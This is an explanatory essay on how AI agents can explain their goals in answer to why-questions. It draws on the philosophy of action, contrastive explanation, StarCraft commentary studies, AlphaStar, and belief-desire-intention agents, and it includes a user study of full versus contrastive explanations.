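# How AI agents should explain their goals when asked why

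## What a why-question about an agent's goals asks

Explainable artificial intelligence is research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Much of it concerns single outputs, such as why a program labelled a picture as a spider. An agent, however, is a program that takes one action after another in some environment, often a game, and many of its actions make sense only in light of what they lead to. People who watch an agent therefore ask about its goals, which are the states of affairs it directs its behaviour towards. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, imagined a passenger whose self-driving car takes an unfamiliar turn, a player whose computer-controlled ally blocks the way, and a commander whose robot has given up an important goal to pursue another. Each would want an explanation, though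 probably not the same kind.

A move from StarCraft II makes the differences easier to see. In this strategy game, players gather minerals, put up buildings and train soldiers to destroy each other's bases. Suppose an agent playing the Terrans, the game's human faction, builds a supply depot in the first half-minute of a match. The depot cannot fight, but it provides eight supply, which every unit uses and of which the starting base provides only 15. The player also needs a depot before building a barracks, where marines (the basic infantry) train. And many players put their first depot at the top of the ramp into their base, where it forms part of a wall. Someone watching the match asks why the agent built the depot.

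### Three questions behind one word

The viewer may want to know why the agent took a particular action, such as building a depot. The explanation is a goal, in this case to train marines. Training marines is itself a subgoal, a step towards a further goal such as an early attack.

The viewer may instead already assume that the agent wants marines, and ask why it has that goal when it could have spent its minerals on more workers. The explanation might be a further goal (the agent means to attack early), a circumstance (its scout found the enemy base undefended), or something about how the agent came to be the way it is. Langley and colleagues' commander has a question of this sort, since it is clear enough what the robot is doing, but not why it swapped goals. Such questions can go on for several rounds. In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) held that we can keep asking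 people what they want a thing for until they tell us what is desirable about it, and that asking "what for?" again after that makes no sense. In a match the chain usually stops at winning, and why the agent should want to win at all is a question for the people who built it.

The viewer may also doubt the whole explanation and ask why anyone should believe that marines are the goal. The answer then has to give evidence, such as that the agent has saved 150 minerals, the price of a barracks, and has parked a worker beside the half-finished depot. The agent need not take part, because an observer can infer its goal from its actions. Researchers study this kind of inference under the name goal recognition. Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* that goal recognition algorithms have become good at matching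 action sequences to goals, but few researchers have tried to explain why an algorithm inferred a particular goal.

Someone who asks why an agent has a goal may want evidence that it has the goal or the agent's reason for having it. It is easy to answer the wrong question, since "because" can introduce either one in everyday English. For example, "It wants marines because a worker is waiting next to the depot" makes sense as evidence about the goal but not as a reason for having it. A system that generates explanations has to know which one the viewer had in mind.

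### Having a reason and acting on it

The answer to a why-question about what an agent did is not always a reason. On Anscombe's account, an action is intentional if a special sense of "Why?" applies to it, in which the answer, "if positive, gives a reason for acting" (quoted in O'Brien, *Actions and questions*). "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" also answers a why-question, but it gives a cause rather than a reason. Someone who replies "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question, while someone who replies "for no particular reason" accepts it but has no reason to give.

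Many learning agents sometimes choose a random action during training in order to explore. If the depot came from such a step, a viewer can find out how it came about, but the agent did not build it for any purpose. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of what philosophy and psychology can offer the field, reports a similar distinction by Daniel Dennett between "how come?" and "what for?". Physics explains how planets came to be round, whereas ball bearings are round because their designers had a use for round ones.

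Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that an agent's reason combines a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind with a belief that this action is of that kind. But he added that someone can have such a reason and act accordingly, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it" (quoted in Speaks, 2004, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a tax on sugary drinks that will reduce child obesity, which is a reason for the Chancellor to introduce it. A corrupt Chancellor introduces it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she then talks to the press about obesity, she cites a true fact and a good reason but still misinforms them about why she acted.

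An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the behaviour, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. An explanation of the depot can also be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose the agent puts its first depot at the top of the ramp in every match, whoever the opponent is, because of some quirk of its training. When the opponent plays a faction known for fast early raids, "It is walling off against a raid" would convince any experienced player. The wall is useful against raids, but that had no part in the agent's choice.

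Designers can have motives for preferring a plausible explanation to a true one. Miller notes that if an explanation is meant to win someone's trust, a less likely but more convincing one may work better than the true cause. Even designers with honest motives may have to trade accuracy for clarity. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) observe that reliability (whether an explanation is correct about the agent) tends to conflict with interpretability (whether the listener can understand and use it). The most reliable account of a complex model would be a detailed breakdown of its code, while the most interpretable might be a simplified description that misleads. Interpretable is not quite the same as plausible, since people can understand an account and still reject it, but pursuing either can make an explanation less accurate.

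The obvious way to test whether the wall story is unfaithful is to replay the match against an opponent that never raids early and see whether the depot moves. If it stays put, the story appears unfaithful. But a faithful explanation can fail this test if a second cause would have produced the same result. Miller's survey includes the case of a man whose remote control would have unlocked the car if his wife had not already used the key. Similarly, an agent might build at the ramp for the sake of the wall but also have a habit that would have put the depot there anyway. The depot would then stay at the ramp even without the threat of a raid.

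It is not quite enough for the goal to cause the action, either. Davidson himself later described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His want and belief caused the movement, but he did not do it intentionally. Similarly, an agent's goal of training marines could set off such a long search that the agent runs out of time and falls back on a default action, which happens to be building a depot. The explanation "It built the depot to get marines" would be right that the goal was a cause but wrong about how it led to the action.

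Davidson concluded that reasons must be causes. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* presents the argument, nothing else would distinguish the reason we acted on from the others we had. Philosophers still dispute this. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, defends the causal theory but considers Davidson's own argument for it faulty, and credits Carl Ginet, George Wilson and Scott Sehon with having answered it. The dispute seems to matter little for AI agents, but the distinction between having a reason and acting on it still applies to them. With a program, unlike with a person, researchers can at least sometimes examine the internal workings to check which reason it acted on.

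### What people put into an explanation of an action

The psychologist Bertram Malle studied how ordinary people explain behaviour, and much of the work on agents borrows Malle's scheme. In Miller's summary, people first sort behaviour into intentional and unintentional. They explain unintentional behaviour just by giving its causes. There are three kinds of explanation for intentional behaviour, and all of them fit the depot example.

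An explanation of why a StarCraft agent built a supply depot can give the agent's reason, meaning the beliefs, desires or values in light of which it acted. For example, the agent wanted marines and believed that it could not build a barracks without a depot. Some agents store their beliefs, desires or values explicitly, including those in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), whose explanations consist of desires, beliefs and "valuings". An explanation can also give the causal history of the reason, which is whatever led to the agent's reasons but was not itself one of them, such as training against opponents who punish a late army. Or it can cite an enabling factor, such as the agent having 100 minerals and a free worker, which explains how the action succeeded but not the motive for it.

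Reasons are the natural answer to why the agent took this action. Causal history better explains why it has this goal, but Miller notes that such explanations make the agent look less rational and less in control, since they don't suggest that it deliberated. An enabling factor is the right answer for a viewer who asks how the agent got a depot so early, but it mostly disappoints one who wanted a motive. Evidence for a belief about the goal falls outside the scheme because it explains an observer's belief, not the agent's behaviour.

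A reason can cite either a belief or a desire. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a boy who opened the window because he believed someone was outside, or because he wanted to see who it was. Both explanations are correct. According to experiments that Miller cites, people favour desires and leave out beliefs that the listener can already see for themselves. A StarCraft player needs to hear only "to get marines", but a newcomer also needs the rule about barracks to see how the answer follows.

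The usual defence of applying a scheme for explaining people to software is that people use the same concepts for artificial agents and expect explanations in those terms. Maartje de Graaf and Malle make this claim, and Miller adopts it, as do Alshehri and colleagues. The first part of the claim has support from 1944, when Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a film of two triangles and a circle moving about a screen, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. This result supports using goals in explanations, but it is also a reason for caution. If people readily attribute goals to a triangle, they will find a story about an agent's goals plausible almost regardless of what the agent is doing.

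Heider judged intention by whether someone who meets an obstacle tries another way to the same end, which is a better criterion than how the behaviour looks. In an illustration Miller repeats from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, Romeo climbs or knocks down a wall that separates him from Juliet, whereas iron filings drawn to a magnet stop when a wall blocks them. The equivalent test in StarCraft would be to destroy the depot. An agent that wants marines should rebuild it, perhaps somewhere safer, while an agent that runs through a fixed list of openings may carry on to the next item without the barracks it can no longer build.

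### Why X and not Y

The main finding in Miller's survey is that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. In Miller's example, someone asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?", and the foil could be leaving it shut, opening the window, or letting Michael open it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but it is useless if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would have explained that just as well.

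A contrastive explanation gives only what made the difference between fact and foil. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) restates Lipton's rule for producing one, which is to cite a cause that is present in the history of the fact and absent from that of the foil. If one barn burned down and its neighbours did not, the explanation should cite the cigarette in its hay, not the oxygen that all the barns had. The rule saves work for both the explainer and the listener. A program that explains why a picture shows a beetle and not a spider can mention six legs without going through eyes, wings and stingers.

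For the depot, the answer depends on the foil. The agent built a depot rather than another worker because it was about to run out of supply. It chose the ramp rather than a spot behind the minerals because of the wall, if that explanation is faithful. If the question is why this agent built a depot so early when its opponent did not, the answer may be that the opponent's faction has no depots. The agent built it at that moment, and not a few seconds earlier, because until then it lacked the resources. The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber sort contrasts in roughly this way, into contrasts between properties of one object, between objects, and between times.

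Answers that cite goals are particularly prone to Elizabeth's problem. "To win" explains the depot, but it would also have explained the extra worker or anything else the agent might sensibly have done. A goal makes a difference only if the foil would have served it less well or would have served some other goal. A useful answer therefore often needs a subgoal at the right level of detail, such as producing marines soon, which the extra worker would have delayed.

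The same goes for the other two why-questions. Someone who asks why the agent has the goal of marines usually has a rival goal in mind, such as a bigger economy, and needs to hear why the agent has marines as its goal instead. Someone who asks why they should believe that the goal is marines and not a wall needs evidence that distinguishes the two. The depot at the ramp doesn't distinguish them, because an agent with either goal would build it. The saved minerals are somewhat better evidence, and a barracks placed well away from the ramp would be nearly conclusive.

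Van Bouwel and Weber think that not every why-question has a hidden foil, because people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity and want the whole causal chain. This seems right, but it doesn't help much in practice. If a system treats "why X?" as "why X and not not-X?", then, as Lipton showed, it has to give the viewer all the causes of X. It's better for the system to guess what the viewer expected to see, assuming that people mostly ask when something surprises them. If it guesses wrong, its answer will be true but won't address the viewer's question.

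### Looking back and looking forward

Explanations can also be about the past or the future. Robert Hoffman and Gary Klein, psychologists who study expert reasoning, distinguish counterfactual reasoning about how the past could have gone differently from "transfactual" reasoning about how the future may go. A retrospective explanation accounts for a past event by describing what led to it and what would have happened otherwise. A prospective explanation tells the viewer what the agent expects or intends to happen, and under which conditions.

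This pair of words conflates whether the viewer asks before or after the action with whether the answer refers back to causes or ahead to outcomes, though all four combinations occur.

| | The answer points back to causes | The answer points ahead to outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer asks before the action | "I am about to build a depot because I have used 14 of my 15 supply." | "I am about to build a depot so that I can train marines, unless a raid comes first." |
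| The viewer asks after the action | "I built it because I had used 14 of my 15 supply. With supply to spare I would have trained a worker." | "I built it so that I could train marines." |

"Retrospective" fits the bottom left of the table and "prospective" the top right. The bottom right causes confusion because the viewer asks about a past action, building the depot, but the answer refers to a later goal, training marines. If the enemy burns down the barracks before any marines are trained, "so that I could train marines" is still just as good an answer, because it describes what the agent was aiming at when it built the depot.

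*Causal Explanations Over Time* (2025), a paper on an agent that plays a Mario game, adds "anticipatory" explanations to its retrospective ones. Anticipatory explanations cover effects that are still uncertain, as well as effects that were in the future when the agent acted but have since happened.

An answer that refers to the past can still give a reason rather than a mere cause. Anscombe's example is revenge, as in "I killed him because he killed my brother." An agent that attacks whichever player attacked it first would call for the same kind of explanation.

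Philosophers disagree about what makes a forward-pointing answer, such as "so that I could train marines", true. A follower of Davidson would treat it as shorthand for the agent's earlier state, in which it wanted marines and believed that a depot would help to get them. Others, including Wilson and Ginet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), regard acting in order to bring something about as basic, and deny that it reduces to causation by a mental state. Davidson's reading is probably more useful to people who build explanation systems, because it gives them something to look for, namely a representation of marines that existed before the depot and played a part in the choice to build it. If there is no such representation, the answer is at best an observer's summary of what the behaviour tends to bring about. Anscombe offers a test that works from outside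 the agent, based on the point that nobody can do one thing in order that another should happen while granting that the other thing won't happen. Researchers can apply it by changing the rules so that depots no longer unlock barracks, letting the agent learn this, and checking whether it still builds depots just as early.

An answer about the future can also be ambiguous. "It will train marines next" may be a forecast or a statement of intention, meaning a goal the agent has committed to and is now acting on. Anscombe distinguished the two by whether they are justified by evidence, as a forecast is, or by a reason for acting, as an intention is. A commentator with no access to the program can make the forecast, and was mistaken if no marines appear. An agent that stated an intention may instead have changed its plan or failed to carry it out. Human teammates care about both forecasts and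 intentions. The rules for good team players collected in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) require an agent to be predictable and, as a separate item, to signal its intentions.

### Why a reward is not yet a goal

Many game-playing agents contain no list of goals from which to read off an answer. They learned by reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by reward. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ (here the minerals, the buildings, the enemies in view), takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$, which is just a number, and arrives in a new state $s'$. Training searches for a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state, and the best policy is the one that collects the most reward in the long run. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action there and follows its policy afterwards.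 Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule by which one common method, Q-learning, improves its estimates after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right)$$

The part in brackets is the difference between the step's newly estimated value (the reward received plus the highest estimated value available from the next state) and the old estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that gap each update closes, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count for less. Once the estimates are good, the agent picks the action with the highest estimate.

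Suppose our agent built the depot because the depot had a Q-value of 0.62 and another worker had 0.58. This explanation is faithful, looks forward and includes a foil, but it tells the viewer almost nothing. A Q-value adds up reward over everything that might follow and doesn't show which events contributed. Marines may have contributed to the depot's value, but nobody can tell from the total.

The reward function does not help much. If the agent receives 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the reward corresponds to a goal, but the goal is the same for every action in the match, so the answer "to win" has the same problem with foils. The reward also omits the subgoals that a person would mention. Rachum and colleagues describe a two-legged robot that engineers reward for forward speed. It learns to stay upright and to walk, though the reward includes neither balance nor gait.

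A worse problem is that agents often learn behaviour that seems to conflict with the reward they received. Rachum and colleagues give the example of warehouse robots that drove at each other at speed and swerved at the last moment. We cannot tell from the reward function alone whether this was an inevitable result of the incentives or a failure to cope with unfamiliar situations. The reward function records what the trainers rewarded, which in Malle's terms makes it part of the causal history. It helps to explain how the agent came to have whatever goals it has, but not what those goals are. Researchers have mostly neglected the question of what an agent's goals are. Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys of explainable reinforcement learning and counted 192 papers that explain whole policies, 105 that explain single actions, and three that explain what the agent is trying to achieve.

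### How researchers test explanations on people

An explanation that looks good to its designers may not help anyone else, so researchers test explanations on people. Langley and colleagues proposed measuring subjective ratings, trust and, more objectively, whether people can predict the agent's behaviour afterwards. These measures can give different results. Sado and colleagues cite work by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal in which the explanations that users considered good were not the ones that helped them predict what the system would do.

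None of the usual measures tests faithfulness directly. The wall story would satisfy most viewers and even help them predict where the next depot goes in any match against a raiding opponent. Their predictions would fail only when the opponent changed, so a study that never changes the opponent cannot reveal the mistake.

Studies repeatedly use four measures. Satisfaction is how good, clear or complete people say an explanation is. Trust is how much people say they would rely on the agent, or how much they do rely on it when given the choice. Action prediction is how accurately people predict what the agent will do next. Goal identification is how accurately people pick the agent's true goal from a list after seeing an explanation, so researchers can use it only if they already know that goal.

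## Which questions StarCraft commentators answer

Professional StarCraft II matches have live commentary, usually from a pair of commentators known as shoutcasters. They explain the play to an audience they cannot see or hear, so they have to guess what viewers want to ask. In *How the Experts Do It*, Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2017) studied shoutcasters as a model for software that would explain an agent's behaviour in real time.

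Dodge and colleagues chose ten matches from top-level tournaments in 2016 and 2017 and picked one game at random from each. Sixteen commentators appear in the recordings, two at a time. The researchers removed jokes and other remarks that didn't explain the game, then labelled the remaining 1,024 explanations by the question each one implicitly answered. The labels came from Brian Lim and Anind Dey, who had studied what people ask about context-aware software (programs that react to their user's circumstances, such as a reminder that checks the calendar). Dodge and colleagues added a label for judgments of how well someone had played. Two researchers separately labelled about a third of the explanations, with 80% overlap between their labels, and then divided up the rest.

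| Question | Count | Share of the 1,024 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 595 | 58% | "The liberators are moving forward as well" |
| What could happen | 376 | 37% | "Going to be chasing those medivacs away" |
| How to | 233 | 23% | "He should definitely try for the counter attack right away" |
| How good or bad was that action | 112 | 11% | "Very good snipe there for Neeb" |
| Why did | 27 | 3% | "that allowed Dark to hold onto that 4th base" |
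| Why didn't | 6 | under 1% | "so we knew it wasn't going to be a pylon rush" |

Liberators and medivacs are aircraft, and Neeb and Dark are players. The counts add up to 1,349 because an explanation that answered several questions got several labels. Every pair of commentators divided their remarks among the questions in much the same way.

Some of these labels are very broad. "What" covers anything about the state of the game, whereas Lim and Dey mostly used it for what a system is doing, so its lead is partly due to the broader definition. "What could happen" covers both what a player could have done and what will happen next, so it mixes some explanations of past play with forecasts.

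The two why labels also cover comments that don't give a player's reasons. The commentator who mentioned Dark's fourth base added that it let Dark produce ultralisks, which are large and expensive fighters. In Malle's terms this is an enabling factor, since it explains how Dark could get ultralisks but not why Dark wanted them. In the pylon example, the commentators ruled out a particular early attack because they had noticed that a probe (a worker) had left some time before. That supports a belief about the player's plan but doesn't explain why the player decided against the attack. But Dodge and colleagues illustrate the label for verdicts with a comment that does give a reason in Malle's sense, that a player "knows he can't fight Neeb front on right now" and has to go around the edges. So the 33 why labels don't measure how often commentators gave a player's reasons, and I would guess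 that the true number is higher.

### Why there are so few whys

The result surprised the researchers, because Lim and Dey had found that users asked for Why explanations more than any other kind. About 48 of Lim and Dey's 250 participants (19%) asked for one, whereas only 3% of the commentators' explanations answered a Why question. The two percentages are hard to compare, since the first is a share of people who wanted explanations from one kind of software and the second is a share of the remarks experts made about a game.

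*The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI*, a later study by Penney, Dodge and colleagues, looked at which questions StarCraft players ask. Twenty students who played the game worked in pairs, watching a 16-minute replay of a professional match and trying to identify the decisions that settled it. The researchers told them that one player was an AI, though both were human. The students asked each other 202 questions, of which 148 (73%) were What questions and 21 (10%) were Why or Why-didn't questions. Two of the ten pairs asked 140 of the 202, so the percentages mostly describe four people. The students may also have held back questions they didn't think their partner could answer. Even so, people who know the game seem to ask few why questions.

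One possible reason is that an informed audience is rarely surprised. Dodge and colleagues note that the recordings were on websites that casual fans may not know about. Lim and Dey had found that people ask why more often when a system does something unexpected. The students fit this pattern, since about half of their why-questions followed a surprise. One student saw many overlords, which provide supply as depots do, and asked "Why do you need so many?"

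Live commentary also leaves no time for digressions. The commentators kept interrupting themselves and each other as new things happened. One pair was so focused on a fight that they missed the destruction of a base elsewhere on the map. Digressions are hard on viewers too, because they have to follow the argument and the game at once.

Answering why also takes more work, because the answer has to link two moments. One commentator explained that the player Snute had seen enemy phoenixes (aircraft) and so was going to build spore crawlers (anti-aircraft buildings). The commentator had to remember what Snute had scouted and connect it to buildings that didn't exist yet. Software faces a similar problem when it has to work out which of many earlier events caused a later one.

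The students' behaviour suggests that time and effort aren't the full explanation. They could pause and rewind, and on average they took about twice the length of the replay. Asking why also doesn't require linking two moments. Surprise seems to explain their questions better, but all three reasons may apply to the commentators, and the data can't separate them. The method may also account for some of the shortage of whys. Penney and colleagues acknowledge that they may have split some whys when they divided overlapping speech into separate remarks. Answers that link two moments are especially easy to lose this way, because the cause can end up in one remark and the effect in the next.

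### How "what" stands in for "why"

Commentators can also convey a reason with less effort by leaving viewers to infer it. In one game, a commentator reported that marines were going for the workers of the player Xy and added, "we need to see some units here for Xy". The report answers a What question, and the added comment answers a What-could-happen question. The commentator didn't state the connection, but anyone who knows the game will infer that the units would come to protect the workers. If the units do arrive, the viewer already knows why. Penney and colleagues call this "satisficing", or settling for an answer that is good enough.

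For the supply depot, the equivalent would be "There's the depot, and we could see marines soon." An experienced player would take this to mean that the depot is for marines, while a newcomer would hear two unrelated facts. The commentator also makes no claim about the player's goal, so the sentence is still true if the depot was meant as part of a wall, and a viewer who assumed it was for marines may never find out.

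General advice can also explain a player's choice. In another game a commentator remarked that with four enemy units across the map "you need to produce more zerglings", which meant even fewer drones for the player Iasonu. Zerglings are cheap fighters and drones are workers. Dodge and colleagues labelled this remark as How-to, but it also answers why Iasonu wasn't making more drones. That answer is contrastive, with more drones as the foil. The commentator only had to match the current situation to a rule, which is much easier than reconstructing what Iasonu was thinking. But the rule gives anyone in that position a reason to make zerglings, so it would sound just as convincing if Iasonu had made them for some other reason.

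Sometimes a single adjective is enough to convey a player's goal. When a commentator pointed out "a really quick third" base, viewers could infer that the player was betting on a strong economy, because the same resources could have gone to soldiers or upgrades. "Very fast lurker den" suggested that the player instead wanted the stronger unit that building unlocks. This only works for viewers who know when players normally build these things.

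### When commentators predict a player's goal

Alshehri and colleagues used the same commentary to study how people explain their guesses about someone's goal, and found that commentators answered Why questions most often. They sorted 1,387 passages into six clusters, took 50 at random from each, and kept the 132 in which commentators predicted what a player was trying to achieve and explained how they could tell. In these passages, commentators also answered What-could-happen questions, by anticipating later events, and How questions, by describing what would have to go right.

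This is compatible with the 3% in the earlier study. A sample of passages in which people explain their predictions will naturally contain many answers to why-questions. More importantly, Dodge and colleagues mostly meant "Why did the player do that?", whereas a commentator who backs up a prediction is answering "Why do you think that's the goal?" The answer to the second question is something the commentator has seen, often still on the screen.

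The two questions can have the same answer. The phoenixes gave Snute a reason to want spore crawlers and the commentator a reason to expect them. The answers match when observers predict what players will do by working out what the players know and want. The answers differ for the probe that had left, because the commentators learned something about the plan from it, but it wasn't anyone's reason for the plan.

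Alshehri and colleagues use the term "observational marker" for the observed fact that best supports a guess about a goal. Commentators relied on these markers even when they were in effect explaining why a player did not have some other goal. They never cited evidence against the other goal, although people did when the researchers asked them about Sokoban, a slower puzzle game. The researchers attributed this to the lack of time and the audience's expertise. Commentators did add background facts that viewers might not know, such as which part of the map a player couldn't see.

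### What an agent could copy

An agent that explains itself live could reasonably mostly describe what is happening, as the commentators do, because its viewers would have no more attention to spare than a tournament audience. It would still need to notice when viewers want a reason, and Penney and colleagues suggest doing this by comparing its play with the standard order in which people construct buildings. The agent would then explain a missing depot but say nothing about one built at the usual time.

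The commentary studies don't show that agents can do without explaining why they acted, because neither tested whether viewers understood the game better afterwards. In another experiment by Lim and Dey, which Alshehri and colleagues cite, explanations of why a system had acted improved people's understanding and trust. An agent that records its reason for building a depot when it makes the decision can look the reason up later, so it may not share the commentators' difficulty with linking two moments. An agent trained by reward may have no such record.

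Commentators also normally see the whole map, while each player sees only the areas near their own units. This can mislead commentators about a player's reasons. An army hidden at the top of a ramp may explain why an attack failed, but it can't be part of the attacker's reason for attacking. In the ten games, the commentators switched to a single player's view 36 times, 29 of them to check what the player's scouting had revealed. An agent limited to its own view wouldn't have to switch. But its viewers might see the hidden army and ask why it walked into an obvious trap. It could give a helpful answer only if it knew they could see more than it did.

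The biggest difference is that commentators infer goals from outside. Penney and colleagues saw experts struggle to do this with AlphaStar, a DeepMind agent that beat two professional players 5–0 each. AlphaStar rarely built the wall at the top of its ramp that human players of its faction consider standard. When it did build one against the professional player MaNa, he complained, "I don't see any tendencies." One likely reason is that MaNa was looking for a single player's habits, but DeepMind had used five different networks.

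In another game AlphaStar put a pylon, a building that provides supply, inside MaNa's base. The commentator Artosis at first called it "about as worthless as anything could ever be". After about eight minutes of analysis he decided it had bought time for an attack and was "a worthwhile sacrifice". MaNa, who was losing 4–0 in the series, had suspected a master plan behind all of AlphaStar's odd moves that game. Neither could check his explanation against what had led AlphaStar to build the pylon.

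Artosis saw the danger himself, and said of other strange moves, "You don't want to just rationalize everything". As Penney and colleagues put it, he was answering the question of why anyone would do that, but people want to know why the agent itself did. Human experts can answer the first question well, and an agent that learned to explain itself by imitating them might learn to answer only that question.

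## Agents with written-down goals asked "why X instead of Y?"

Artosis couldn't check his account of the pylon because AlphaStar keeps no readable record of its reasons, but some agents do keep one. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, whose design goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of human planning, stores its beliefs, the goals it desires, and which of those goals it has committed to. Jasinski (2022) describes the usual cycle in *Geração de explicações contrastivas para seleção de objetivos em agentes BDI*. The program lists the goals it could pursue, commits to some of them, carries out one step, takes in new information, and drops any goal that it has achieved or that has become impossible. Programmers write the goals and plans by hand, so an explanation can draw on reasons that are already in the program.

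### Putting together a full answer

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Michael Winikoff uses the example of an agent that fetches coffee. Its program is a goal-plan tree, with the overall goal at the top, subgoals below it and actions at the bottom. Some goals require every step beneath them, while others are choices between options. The agent can get coffee from three places. The kitchen's coffee is free but poor, and the agent needs a staff card to get it. A colleague called Ann has decent coffee in her office, but the agent can only get it when she is there. The shop sells good coffee. If the agent chooses the kitchen, it has to get a card (its own or a colleague's), walk there and get the coffee.

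Suppose Ann is out, the agent has money and a colleague's card is available, but the agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. Someone asks why it fetched its own card. The program builds the answer from desires, beliefs and valuings, which are preferences between options.

The program finds the desires by moving up the tree from the action. It skips goals that are choices, because "I want coffee" is less informative than "I want kitchen coffee". The beliefs are the conditions that made the action possible and any failed conditions that ruled out other options. The program leaves out conditions that an earlier step brought about. For example, an agent that pays at the shop doesn't cite being at the shop, because it has just walked there. For valuings, the program looks for available options that the agent didn't take, and adds that the agent preferred the one it took.

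These rules produce six factors for the staff card. Only two of them remain if the question is why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's.

| Factor | Does it stay if the foil is a colleague's card? |
|---|---|
| The agent wanted kitchen coffee | No, because either card would have served this goal |
| It had its own card | Yes |
| A staff card was available | No, because this is a condition for kitchen coffee, whichever card it uses |
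| Ann was not in her office | No, because this concerns where to get coffee |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Yes |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No, because this also concerns where to get coffee |

The filtering depends on where the paths to the two actions split, which here is the choice of card. The program removes any goal that both actions serve, such as wanting kitchen coffee, along with the conditions attached to it, such as the availability of a staff card. It also ignores choices the agent made higher up the tree. Ann's absence and the preference for the kitchen over the shop explain why the agent needed a card, but not whose card it took.

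Another filter removes the conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that people ask about the first thing that surprised them. Someone who asks only about the walk to the kitchen has presumably accepted that the agent fetched a card. The filter has no effect when the question is about fetching the card, because that was the agent's first action.

Contrastive answers about actions therefore often contain no goals. If someone asked a StarCraft agent with such a tree why it built its depot on the ramp instead of behind the minerals, the answer would leave out its goal of getting marines, because a depot in either place would serve that goal. Leaving it out is right, as with Elizabeth and the air conditioning, but someone who doesn't already know the agent's goal won't learn it from the answer.

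An answer can restore the purpose by describing what the foil would have led to. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) does this for a program that schedules hospital nurses under twenty written policies. Each violation adds penalty points. For example, understaffing a shift adds five plus the number of missing nurses, and splitting up a nurse's weekly days off adds three. To explain an assignment, the program works out what would have happened without it and looks for penalties, so it might answer that the night shift would have been short of staff. The program can only find outcomes that somebody has already written down as bad.

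### When the viewer does not name a foil

Often a viewer asks "why did you do that?" without naming an alternative. Winikoff's program then checks every action that could have started a different option, and leaves a factor out of its answer only if it would do so for all of those alternatives. This avoids guessing the wrong alternative but makes the answer longer.

For the staff card, the possible foils are fetching a colleague's card, walking to Ann's office and walking to the shop. Applying the rules to the walk to the shop removes none of the six factors, so a viewer who names no foil still gets the full answer. The rules even keep Ann's absence, which explains why the agent didn't go to her office but is irrelevant to the shop.

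Contrastive explanations probably shorten the answer less when the viewer leaves the foil unstated, and in the coffee example the contrastive explanation is as long as the full one. The paper's comparisons of length used one named foil at a time. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each and compared the full and contrastive explanations for every action and every possible foil. Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stopped growing, so the difference in length increased with the size of the full explanation.

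### What people made of the answers

Winikoff also tested the explanations on people recruited online. He analysed 104 of 161 responses, about 35 in each of three groups, after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Everyone read about three actions by a robot making pancakes and three by a drone in a search-and-rescue operation. One group saw full explanations, one saw contrastive explanations and one saw none. All three groups then compared the two kinds of explanation side by side.

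| What the system did | What the contrastive explanation cited | Statements in the full explanation | Which one people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot took ingredients from the cupboard | The ingredients were at home | 5 | Contrastive |
| Robot mixed by hand | It had no mixer | 3 | Contrastive |
| Robot flipped the pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | 4 | Full |
| Drone with a low battery flew towards a charging station | It was not at the station | 4 | Full |
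| Drone handed supplies to a responder | It was there with the supplies and had not yet delivered them | 7 | No significant preference |
| Drone flew towards the depot | It had no supplies and was not at the depot | 7 | No significant preference |

People who saw contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who saw full ones. Median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone with contrastive explanations. With full explanations, the medians were 3.0 and 3.17, but the paper is inconsistent about which median belongs to which system. Contrastive explanations also made people more confident that the robot had acted correctly when it took the ingredients and when it mixed by hand. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the quality of the explanations or the amount of detail.

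People who saw full explanations were less sure that the system had done the right thing than people who saw no explanation, both when the robot used the spatula and when the drone went to charge. Winikoff also writes that full explanations reduced trust compared with no explanation, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Contrastive explanations did not significantly beat no explanation on either measure, so their advantage over full explanations may be mostly that they did less harm.

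Even the drop in confidence is uncertain. Winikoff corrected for comparing three groups but does not report correcting for testing six scenarios. A simple correction would multiply the p-values of 0.010 and 0.012 by six, putting both slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The robot's trust result and the four clear preferences would remain significant after the same kind of correction.

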